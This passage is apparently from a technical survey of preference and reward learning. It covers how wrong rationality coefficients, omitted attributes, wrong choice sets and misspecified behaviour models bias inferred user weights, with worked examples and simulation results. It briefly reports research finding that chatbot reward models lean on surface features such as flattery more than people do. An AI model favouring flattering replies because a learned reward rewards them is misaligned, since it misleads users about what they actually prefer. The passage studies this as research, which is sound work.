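Now suppose that the feature differences follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Showing the two replies in random order is enough to make the mean zero. Stein's lemma, which comes from integration by parts, then says that for any reasonably smooth curve h and any fixed vector v,

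average of h(v·d) d = Σv × average of h′(v·d)

Applying it to both sides gives

Σw* × (average slope of g) = Σw × β × (average slope of σ)

The averages are scalars and Σ cancels, so w is a positive multiple of w*. The shape of the user's curve affects only the length of the estimate, and correlations between attributes don't change its direction.

Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems*, use this lemma to show that such fits are proportional to ordinary least squares, and trace the idea to Fisher in the 1930s and Brillinger in 1982. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions for choice models with several options, but conceded that the key assumption was too restrictive in general. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors*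 (2014) derives the same result for the particular case of yes-or-no answers. The result also follows from a formula that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove for preference data in *The Sign Estimator*, if all the answers come from one person.

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) gives the most general classical version, replacing the normal distribution with a weaker condition. For any other weights v, the average of v·d among questions with the same true utility difference w*·d must be a linear function of w*·d. Any elliptically symmetric distribution of feature differences meets this condition. The condition is enough because the log-loss is convex, so replacing v·d with its average at each value of w*·d can't raise the expected loss. If the linear function passes through zero, that average is a multiple of w*·d, so for every v, some multiple of the true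 weights does at least as well.

Li and Duan also require the expected loss to have a minimum at finite weights. A user who never errs violates this condition when the weights can be any length, because longer weights always fit better. Capping their Euclidean length restores a minimum, which lies in the right direction if the normally distributed differences are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The preferences of the user in the counterexample can therefore be learned with different questions and a different length convention.

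When the weights must sum to one, however, the learner's estimate can still be wrong even if the differences are normally distributed. Provided no weight hits zero, the same derivation again gives w = κ w* + (1 − κ) m, where κ, the ratio of the two average slopes (including the factor β), replaces c. A wrong curve therefore causes the same kind of error as a wrong coefficient.

Letting the learner fit the length of the weight vector doesn't help much either if the questions are unsuitable. Consider a user who cares equally about two attributes, with weights (1, 1) and β = 1, but who answers one question in five at random. In half the questions, the two replies differ only by one point of helpfulness, and in the other half only by three points of humour. The user picks the better reply 68.5% of the time in the first half and 86.2% in the second. A logistic learner with β = 1 matches both rates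 exactly with weights of 0.78 and 0.61. Rescaled to sum to one, these are (0.56, 0.44) instead of the true (0.5, 0.5). The random answers lower the humour weight more because, without them, the user would almost always have picked the funnier reply. If the differences had been normally distributed with the same spreads, the learner would have recovered the even split.

Erdogdu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of question distributions outside the favourable case, the fitted coefficients are still nearly proportional to the least-squares ones, with a gap on the order of one over the number of attributes. This gives little assurance when an assistant works with only two or three attributes. Even the least-squares coefficients are guaranteed to point in the true direction only under a condition like Li and Duan's.

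Learners also transform the questions in ways that break the symmetry. Shen and colleagues divide each feature difference by its largest entry, so that every pair lies on the surface of a cube. This discards how far apart the two texts were, so if the user finds it easier to judge texts that differ more, the learner can't account for why some answers are more reliable.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the model trained on them. This is compatible with the older theorems, because they cover only weighted sums of normally distributed scores, while Kallus studies rewards that may be any function a language model can represent. Kallus also points out that length matters when an assistant trades reward against staying close to an original model, because the result depends on the reward's scale unless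 the designer fixes in advance how far the assistant may move.

### The error in simulation

Oh and colleagues also looked for the failure in simulated conversations and summaries. In the assistant task, the attributes were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the simulated user had weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). In the summary task, ready-made scoring programs rated summaries on faithfulness and two other measures of quality, and the user had weights (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). For each task, a language model wrote 320 replies to one prompt, and the researchers drew 1,000 pairs as the pool of questions. The users answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula, either without error or with β* = 5. With β* = 5, they answered about 10% of the assistant questions and 20% of the summary questions incorrectly.

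The researchers measured two things: the distance between the estimated and true weights, and the misprediction rate, which is the share of pairs that the estimated weights rank differently from the true ones. For the standard update with randomly chosen questions, the misprediction rates were:

| Task | User's real coefficient | After 10 answers | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | infinite | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
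| Assistant | 5 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Summary | infinite | 19.4% | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| Summary | 5 | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |

On the assistant task, the learner learned nothing useful from 90 further answers, even when all of them were correct. The summary figures are less clear-cut because they were still falling slowly at 100 answers, so they may include some error that more data would remove. But the learner did slightly worse after 100 perfect answers than after 100 answers from the user who was often wrong. This is hard to explain by chance variation in the answers, but a fixed coefficient would produce it.

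The standard update in these two tasks assumed β = 1. The true value was 5 or infinity, so c was at least 5 in every row of the table. At c = 5, the formula for uncorrelated, equally spread attributes puts the estimate for the assistant user in the helpfulness corner, (0, 1, 0), which is 0.37 from the true weights. In one set of assistant runs, Oh and colleagues report an average distance of 0.35 after five answers, 0.29 after ten and 0.35 again after 20. They give a similar explanation, that the standard update favours weights far on the winning side of each answer, so the estimate drifts towards a corner.

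The researchers also varied the user's reliability from β* = 1 upwards and measured the error after 20 answers for four combinations of update rule and question choice. Only the standard update with random questions did not become more accurate as the user became more reliable.

Oh and colleagues chose users whose weights lie where the answers to many of the questions change, so that differences between the methods would show clearly. A small error in the weights therefore flips more predictions than it would for most people. But a large error in the weights can still produce a low misprediction rate. In the counterexample with N = 20, the learner mispredicts only one question in 20, although its weights are almost as wrong as they could be.

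The comparison also put the standard update at a disadvantage. When the researchers tried assumed coefficients of 1, 2 and 5 with an error-free user, the update's accuracy depended noticeably on the choice. They argue that a designer would need to know the user's noise level in advance to set the coefficient well. The learner could instead infer it, as in Shen and colleagues' work, but none of the four combinations did this.

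## Is it safer to assume too much noise or too little?

When a learner uses a fixed rationality coefficient, the designer often has to guess its value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) advise guessing low, which means treating the user as noisier than they may be. This advice suits a learner that gets only a handful of answers. With many answers, guessing either low or high can cause the lasting error described in the previous section.

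### The gridworld experiments

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person teaching an agent to cross a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. The agent must work out how much reward each colour is worth by considering 1,000 candidate reward vectors, all of geometric length one. The person can steer the agent (a demonstration), choose between two paths (a comparison) or halt the agent partway along its planned path (a stop signal). A version of the Bradley-Terry formula models all three kinds of feedback, extended to more than two options for demonstrations and stop signals.

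The study compared a default learner that assumed a coefficient of β = 1, an oracle that knew the true β, and a learner that fitted β beforehand. Each then received five pieces of feedback. The main measure was regret, which is 0 if an agent acting on the learner's estimate does as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than a random agent.

When the person was much noisier than the default learner's β = 1 implied, that learner had much more regret than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When the person was more reliable than the default learner assumed, its regret was about as low as the others'. This asymmetry is the reason for the advice to guess a low β. A further test with short-sighted demonstrators also supported that advice, since lowering the default to 0.5 narrowed the gap to the fitted learner and raising it to 5 widened it.

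Regret measures how well the agent behaves, not whether the weights are right. When Ghosal and colleagues instead measured the squared distance between estimated and true reward vectors, underestimating the coefficient did increase the error. They explain that very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too. The learner's estimate is the mean of its posterior, and the mean of widely scattered vectors of length one is shorter than one, even if it points the right way.

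### Calibrating the coefficient

To fit the coefficient, the researchers gave the simulated person a known reward to pursue and chose the β that made the resulting feedback most probable. For comparisons, this means maximising

Σᵢ log σ(β Δᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the known advantage of the option the person chose in comparison i, and is negative if they chose the worse one. With four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, the fitted coefficients were off by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average.

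Twenty answers can be much less informative when the options are close. Suppose the better reply is ahead by one unit of utility in every calibration question. If a user picks it 16 times out of 20, the estimated coefficient is log(16/4) ≈ 1.4, with a standard error of about 0.6. If a user picks it all 20 times, the estimate is infinite, although someone who errs once in 20 questions on average has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. A prior on the coefficient keeps the estimate finite.

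Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. For each reward function, they fitted the coefficient to the same person's feedback on the other four. The fitted coefficient worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner also chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

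These results rest on 35 trials from seven people, who followed a scoring rule on the screen. Someone who reads a score accurately may still be erratic when judging which of two jokes they like better. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving a person an artificial goal for calibration can be difficult, and suggest that in practice a learner could infer the coefficient from ordinary feedback while allowing for uncertainty about the reward.

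### When the mistakes are not random

The researchers also simulated three biases. A myopic person discounts later rewards too heavily. A person with extremal bias judges a path by its most intense moment instead of its total. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. No coefficient describes any of these people exactly, but fitting one still reduced regret for myopic and extremal demonstrators. When a demonstrator had both biases, average regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for an oracle given the biases. Fitting did not help with optimism and helped little with myopic stop signals.

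One problem with optimism was that the best coefficient changed from one reward to another, so a value fitted to a known reward did not suit the unknown one. But even a stable coefficient and a close fit did not guarantee that the learner would find the right reward. With extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps later counts for a hundredth as much), the model reproduced the person's behaviour almost perfectly and the coefficient barely varied. The fitted learner still did worse than the oracle, because nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

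### Testing the arguments for guessing low

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. One, which is correct, is that when a person picks the worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient β rises. Suppose the user with weights (0.8, 0.2) on helpfulness and humour mistakenly picks the less helpful reply in a pair with feature difference (1, −1). Under the true weights, the probability of this answer is 35% if the learner assumes β = 1, 5% at β = 5, and about six in a million at β = 20.

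A learner that assumes an error-free user gives wrong answers zero probability under the true weights. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer then reduces its belief in the true weights to zero, and no later answer can raise it. If the user later answers the same question correctly, no weights fit both answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, as for Oh and colleagues' simulated assistant user at β* = 5, the true weights have only a 12% chance of remaining possible after 20 questions.

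Raising the assumed coefficient β can make the learner less confident, contrary to another proposition. The proof compares only β = 0, where the posterior is the same as the prior, with infinite β, where the posterior keeps only the weights that agree with the answers. Suppose the only candidate weights are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and the user picks the more helpful reply. The learner's belief in (0.8, 0.2) rises from 54% at β = 1 to 57% at β = 3, then falls to 50.5% at β = 20, because a nearly error-free user with either set of weights would pick that reply.

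Over many answers, the relationship can reverse. In the previous section's counterexample with 20 questions in the pool, after 1,000 answers, a learner that assumes β = 1 has a posterior concentrated at the wrong corner, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A learner that assumes no errors has a posterior with a standard deviation of about 0.06, spread over a range that contains the truth.

The remaining proposition is that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate no matter what coefficient the learner assumes. If this were true, assuming too low a coefficient would do no harm when the user is reliable. But the proposition is false, because it contradicts the counterexample, which is correct.

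A single comparison shows the mistake. The first reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for humour, and the second scores 0 and 3. The user with weights (0.8, 0.2) correctly picks the first. At β = 1, the probability of that choice is

e^(utility of the first) / (e^(utility of the first) + e^(utility of the second))

In their proof, Ghosal and colleagues leave out the denominator, the normalising term, as though it were the same for every reward. It isn't:

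| Weights | Utility of first reply | Utility of second reply | Numerator only | Probability of the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), the truth | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 65% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 27% |

The weights (0, 1) give the largest numerator, even though under them the user should have picked the other reply. The weights (1, 0) give the highest actual probability. The true weights do not score highest on either measure.

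For this comparison, the proposition holds only when β is zero, where all weights fit equally well, or infinite, where all weights that agree with the answer fit equally well. Changing the convention for the length of the weights does not make it hold at other values of β. If the geometric length is fixed at one, as in the gridworld, the most likely weight vector points along the feature difference, whatever the true weights are. If the length is free, doubling the true weights always improves the fit.

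A learner with the correct coefficient would also find that (1, 0) best fits a single answer, but the user's later mistakes would pull the estimate back.

### What each wrong guess costs in the long run

This example uses the previous section's user, with weights (0.4, 0.6) and a real coefficient of 2. The replies differ only by one point of helpfulness in half the questions, and only by one point of humour in the other half. The user picks the better reply 69% of the time in the first half and 77% in the second. The weights must sum to one. For each assumed coefficient, the table gives the limit of the estimate and compares the posterior's width with how much the estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated.

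| Assumed β (real value: 2) | Where w₁ settles (truth: 0.40) | Posterior width ÷ real scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Assuming too much noise (setting β too low) exaggerates the user's priorities, as the scaling formula predicts. Setting β too high by a factor of two hardly moves the estimate, but it makes the posterior too narrow. At an assumed β of 8, only about 57% of nominal 95% intervals contain even the value the learner is converging to.

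Guessing far too high distorts the weights as well, for a different reason. When β is large, the log-loss for an answer that contradicts the weights is roughly β times the utility difference, and the loss for other answers is close to zero. The average loss is therefore about

(β/2) × (0.31 w₁ + 0.23 (1 − w₁))

which is lowest at w₁ = 0. The learner puts its weight on the attribute where the user errs least. The small-difference formula misses this effect.

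Underestimating rationality helps early on by limiting overconfidence and the damage from one bad answer, but it does not keep the estimate accurate as answers accumulate. After 100 answers, the learner that assumes β = 0.5 typically has a posterior mean of about 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.24, because the prior still holds the estimate near the middle. After 10,000 answers, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Ghosal and colleagues gave their learners five pieces of feedback, too few to reveal this difference between early and late estimates.

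The long-run error here depends on the fixed sum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when rewards can be any size, a wrong coefficient doesn't change the ranking of possible ways of behaving.

### Slips, near-ties and systematic errors

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the options grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rejected that assumption when they trained agents on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error even when the choice is obvious, and assumed that 10% of answers were random. This gives a mixture likelihood:

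P(user picks the first reply) = (1 − ε) σ(β w·d) + ε/2

where ε is the share of random answers. With ε = 0.1, every predicted probability lies between 5% and 95%, so one answer can change the odds between two weight vectors by a factor of at most 19. Without the allowance, a learner with β = 5 would give a wrong answer to a question with a utility gap of 3 a probability of about three in ten million.

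Leaving slips out of the model changes the limit that the estimate approaches, as it did for the user in the previous section who answered one question in five at random. Estimating ε and β together requires gaps of different sizes, because slips cause most of the errors at large gaps, while β matters most at small ones. If every gap is one unit and the user picks the better reply 75% of the time, β could be about 1.1 if there are no slips, or infinite if half the answers are random.

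Systematic errors are a separate problem. A user who always favours longer replies will usually pick the worse reply when it is the longer one. No positive β and no ε below one can represent this, because the mixture likelihood always makes the better reply more likely to be chosen. The error therefore biases the estimated weights.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, simulates these faults separately. Its artificial teachers can be noisy near ties, flip their answers at a constant rate, or pay most attention to the end of a clip. (Flipping 5% of answers has the same effect as giving 10% at random.)

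### Estimating reliability for each user and question

Recent methods estimate reliability from the data instead of guessing one value for everyone. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give each chatbot user an attentiveness score η, which is 1 − ε in the mixture likelihood. They propose showing users pairs of replies from two models, since attentive users should favour the stronger model more often. But a user who prefers model A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if A is better 60% of the time, or have η = 0.2, if A is always better. Cai and Li resolve this ambiguity by assuming they know how often A is better, which experts could estimate from a few dozen examples. The method could still give a low score to an attentive user with unusual tastes.

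*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, estimates each annotator's reliability together with the quantities they judge. The prior on reliability has a mean of 0.83. According to the paper, the resulting scores should be read as model estimates, not measured accuracies.

One value of β per person may not be enough, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore makes β a function of the context and learns it along with the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. Each answer's influence on the estimate is proportional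 to its β, so giving suspect answers a low β reduces their influence, provided that the method can identify them.

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes. The error-free user in the counterexample would get a perfect score, but so could someone with a stable bias. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) can represent such a bias because it estimates how often each annotator gives each answer for each possible true preference. But it relies on several annotators sharing one true preference, which an assistant learning one person's tastes cannot assume.

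Users can also report their confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study of controller vibrations, 13 participants rated their certainty from 1 to 5 after every choice. The learner converted each rating into a noise level, from 9.0 for "very unsure" down to 0.01 for "very sure", using values from pilot studies and simulations. Apart from a small fixed allowance for other noise, it treated a "very sure" answer as almost error-free, so a mistaken one could distort the estimate nearly as much as under an infinite coefficient. Their simulation did not test this, because the simulated user never made mistakes and its confidence always matched the real difference in utility.

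Response times need no extra question. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, evidence drifts towards the better option with random jitter until it reaches a threshold. As *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, a standard version of this model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the times are ignored. If v is the drift, which stands for the utility difference, and a is the threshold, which stands for care, then

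P(user picks the better reply) = σ(2av), and average time = (a/v) tanh(av)

Choices depend only on the product av, just as they depend only on the product of β and w in the Bradley-Terry model, but response times can be used to separate a from v. A user with v = 0.5 and a = 1 and another with v = 1 and a = 0.5 both pick the better reply 73% of the time, but the first takes four times as long on average. This comparison works only if the jitter is equally strong in both users.

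*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly proves that models that adapt to a new user from examples cannot adapt to every possible user from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applied the idea to an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, and found that response times affected the estimates.

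Recorded times also include reading time, which is longer for long replies. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and compares them only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard Bradley-Terry learner.

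## What if the user cares about something the model leaves out, or chooses in a way it does not describe?

Even if its model has the user's exact noise level, a learner can settle on the wrong weights when the user cares about an attribute the model leaves out. The missing attribute affects the user's answers, and the learner assigns that effect to whichever modelled attributes are correlated with it.

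### A missing attribute

Suppose a user weighs helpfulness and brevity equally, at 0.5 each, and answers with β = 1, which the learner knows. The scoring program rates replies only for helpfulness. Helpful replies tend to be long, so the two feature differences, h for helpfulness and b for brevity, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.6. The learner estimates a single weight, v, which can be any size.

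For small utility differences, the standard update looks for the weights whose predicted advantages are closest, in mean square, to the real ones. The learner predicts an advantage of vh, while the real one is 0.5h + 0.5b, so v minimises

average of (vh − 0.5h − 0.5b)²

Setting the slope to zero gives

v = 0.5 + 0.5 × cov(h, b) / var(h) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) states the same formula for linear regression: the bias is the omitted variable's effect times its covariance with the included variable, divided by the included variable's variance.

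More answers don't correct the error. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the exact limit of the estimate is about 0.19. After 10,000 answers, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the true weight of 0.5 is 15 standard deviations away.

The error affects the assistant's replies once the assistant has to trade helpfulness against another attribute. Suppose the user also gives humour a weight of 0.3, the learner models humour, and humour is unrelated to the other two attributes. The learner then estimates weights of about 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.3 for humour, and the ratio between them is exact if the differences are normally distributed. If two replies are equally long, but one is a point more helpful and the other a point funnier, the user prefers the more helpful one and the assistant sends the funnier one.

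If the user cares enough about brevity, the estimated weight on helpfulness can have the wrong sign. With true weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on brevity, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the posterior concentrates on a negative weight, which would mean that the user dislikes helpful replies.

The bias depends on the pool of questions as well as on the user. If the more helpful replies in the pool were usually the shorter ones, with a correlation of +0.6, the first user's weight would be estimated at 0.8 instead of 0.2. If the correlation were zero, the bias would disappear and brevity would only add noise.

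Correlation between two attributes is much less harmful when the model includes both. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers two modelled attributes, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, whose scores have a correlation of 0.9. They favour different replies in only 14% of pairs, and only those pairs show how the user trades one against the other. The estimate therefore varies more from sample to sample, but that error shrinks with more answers.

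A low estimate for helpfulness is also hard to interpret. The user may not care about helpfulness, or may dislike the length that comes with it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in hiring. If female applicants do more public service and the model has no feature for that, other features that vary with gender stand in for it. The model can then treat men and women differently even though the decisions it learned from were unbiased. In practice, this is often indistinguishable from bias in the decisions.

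Reward models for chatbots may have a similar problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 training examples and found that some surface features were more common in the replies people chose. The trained models often relied on those features more than people did. Missing attributes could produce this pattern if the surface features accompany qualities that people wanted but the models failed to capture. The study doesn't isolate that cause.

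Measuring an attribute badly has a related effect. If the scoring program's random error has the same variance as true helpfulness, and helpfulness is unrelated to the other attributes, the estimated weight on helpfulness halves. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners that compute features from an imperfect belief about what happened, while people judge what really happened. The error in the reward then includes a term that depends on the error in that belief, in addition to the usual error from finite data.

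If a designer instead leaves brevity in the random part of the utility, two brief replies will share some of their disturbance, which violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that disturbances are independent. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves for a probit model that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal such correlations, but that asking people to pick the best of three options can.

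### The wrong set of alternatives

A choice is evidence about someone's preferences only relative to the other options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

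With more than two options, the choice formula becomes

P(user picks option c) = e^(β × utility of c) / sum of e^(β × utility of c′) over every option c′ in the choice set

The alternatives appear only in the denominator of the choice probability, but a mistake about them can reverse which weights the evidence favours. Suppose an assistant shows two replies and hides a third behind a button the user never presses. The visible replies score (1, 3) and (0, 3) on helpfulness and humour, and the hidden one scores (3, 1). The user has weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1. The learner knows β and is deciding whether the weights are (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), but it assumes the user read all three replies.

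| Reply the user picks | How often the user really picks it | Learner's prediction under (0.8, 0.2), the truth | Learner's prediction under (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 69% | 21% | 47% |
| (0, 3) | 31% | 9% | 39% |

Someone who wanted help would probably have picked the hidden reply, so either visible choice counts as evidence for the wrong weights. After ten answers, seven for the first reply and three for the second, the odds against the true weights are about 20,000 to one.

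Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed choice set relates to the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person picks something the learner thought impossible, because the learner would notice the mistake at once.

To compare the classes, the researchers simulated a person demonstrating a route through 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The learner had to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets, one real and one assumed, in each of four grids. The person gave the single best demonstration in the real set, and the learner updated once using the assumed set. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

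| Class | Assumed set compared with the real one | Could the person choose the best option? | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | Mostly too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | Mostly too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | Mostly too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | Mostly too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | Varied | 2.06 |

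The median regret was zero in every class, and the mean for B3 is high because of a few runs with very large regret, the worst at 24.7. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the learner assumes they chose from. For example, the person may have picked the least bad of several poor routes through lava, while the learner assumes the alternatives were all shorter routes with less lava. The learner then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, when the opposite is true.

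The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is therefore zero if both orders are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. This applies only to the average. Regret across individual runs in these classes had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so harm in some runs cancelled benefit in others.

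Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because that makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The case against B3 is strong, but with 24 runs, the difference in regret between A1 and A2 could easily be due to chance. A large set can also do harm, as it does with the hidden reply, which belongs to class B2. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner also considered one that avoided the lava altogether, and this extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

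Each of these experiments used one demonstration, so they measure only the error from a single update. If the user never looks at the third reply, the same mistake recurs with every answer, and the misleading evidence accumulates.

### The wrong account of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends preference learning from single choices to sequences of actions. The learner watches someone act and infers their reward function, which plays the role of the preference weights. This requires a model of how people act on their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans argued in a 2017 essay that such a model can be wrong about what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, the learner may infer that they enjoy walks.

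Their main example is procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows each day. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's behaviour with two models. One assumed that she was rational apart from random noise of unknown size. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she did write it, high noise became the model's explanation for the whole sequence, and its estimate of R returned almost to where it had started. The other model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

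They also argue that a model with the wrong reward can predict behaviour better than one with the right reward. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal can predict less accurately overall if it is slightly vague about how people pursue goals.

Suppose the "enjoys boring work" model gives 99% probability to the boring task every day, and so 1% to what the person does on day 100. Its total log-loss over the 100 days is 5.6. If the model with the right goal gives 94% to the correct action every day, its total is 6.2. Bayes' rule therefore shifts the odds towards the wrong model by a factor of 1.8, or about 350 after ten such periods. The wrong model would then predict that the person will keep doing boring work even when a shortcut to the goal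 appears.

A user who knows that the assistant is learning might also choose an answer to teach it something. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Milli and Dragan in which a learner that wrongly assumed its user was teaching always did worse than one that wrongly assumed its user was choosing in the ordinary way.

### Which wrong models still recover the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which deviations from a model do no harm. They define a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The person really acts according to another function, g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R that satisfies

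f(R) = g(R*)

where R* is the person's true reward. The model f is robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that f can reproduce any behaviour g produces.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two rewards must have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. The results for the three most common models are:

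| The learner assumes that the person | Deviations that preserve the best policies | Deviations that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Is Boltzmann-rational (the sequential version of Bradley-Terry) | Any, if every action has some chance and the best ones have the highest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

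Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function, so the Boltzmann model's tolerance doesn't cover the learner in the example of the user who skims long replies. That user picks the better reply most often on both kinds of question. A learner that could give every question its own reward would match both answer rates and identify the better reply each time. The learner in the example can't match both, which breaks the requirement that f can reproduce the behaviour, and its weights end up wrong.

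Tolerating a wrong β also requires the rescaled reward to stay within the size the learner allows, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A fixed sum of weights breaks this condition.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards) or a wrong model of the actions' consequences. The 2022 analysis treated rewards as either equivalent or not, so it could not say how large the resulting errors were. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that:

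- With a wrong discount rate, however small the mistake, no model of a very broad class can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true of a wrong model of consequences.
- If the person's behaviour differs slightly from the model's prediction, no continuous model can guarantee any error below 1.

For the discount rate, they imagine a person who can go from a start to a finish directly or through a middle stop. Starting from any reward function, they add 0.9x to the reward for the step into the middle stop and subtract x from the reward for the step out of it. For someone who discounts by 0.9 per step, the two changes cancel, so behaviour stays the same whatever x is. For someone who discounts by 0.91, the route through the middle becomes worse by 0.01x. If x is 1,000, that is 10 units, which can easily reverse the choice of route. If the mismatch in discounting is smaller, a larger x produces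 the same effect.

The second result has a simpler cause. A person with a weight of 0.01 on helpfulness picks the more helpful of two otherwise equal replies 50.25% of the time. If some quirk lowers that rate to 49.75%, the learner infers a weight of −0.01, and the ranking reverses. Forbidding small rewards doesn't prevent this in sequential problems, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of changes that cancel, like 0.9x and −x, and only a tiny part of it may affect behaviour.

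### When a small modelling error causes a small reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a negative result. It applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any data set, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible.

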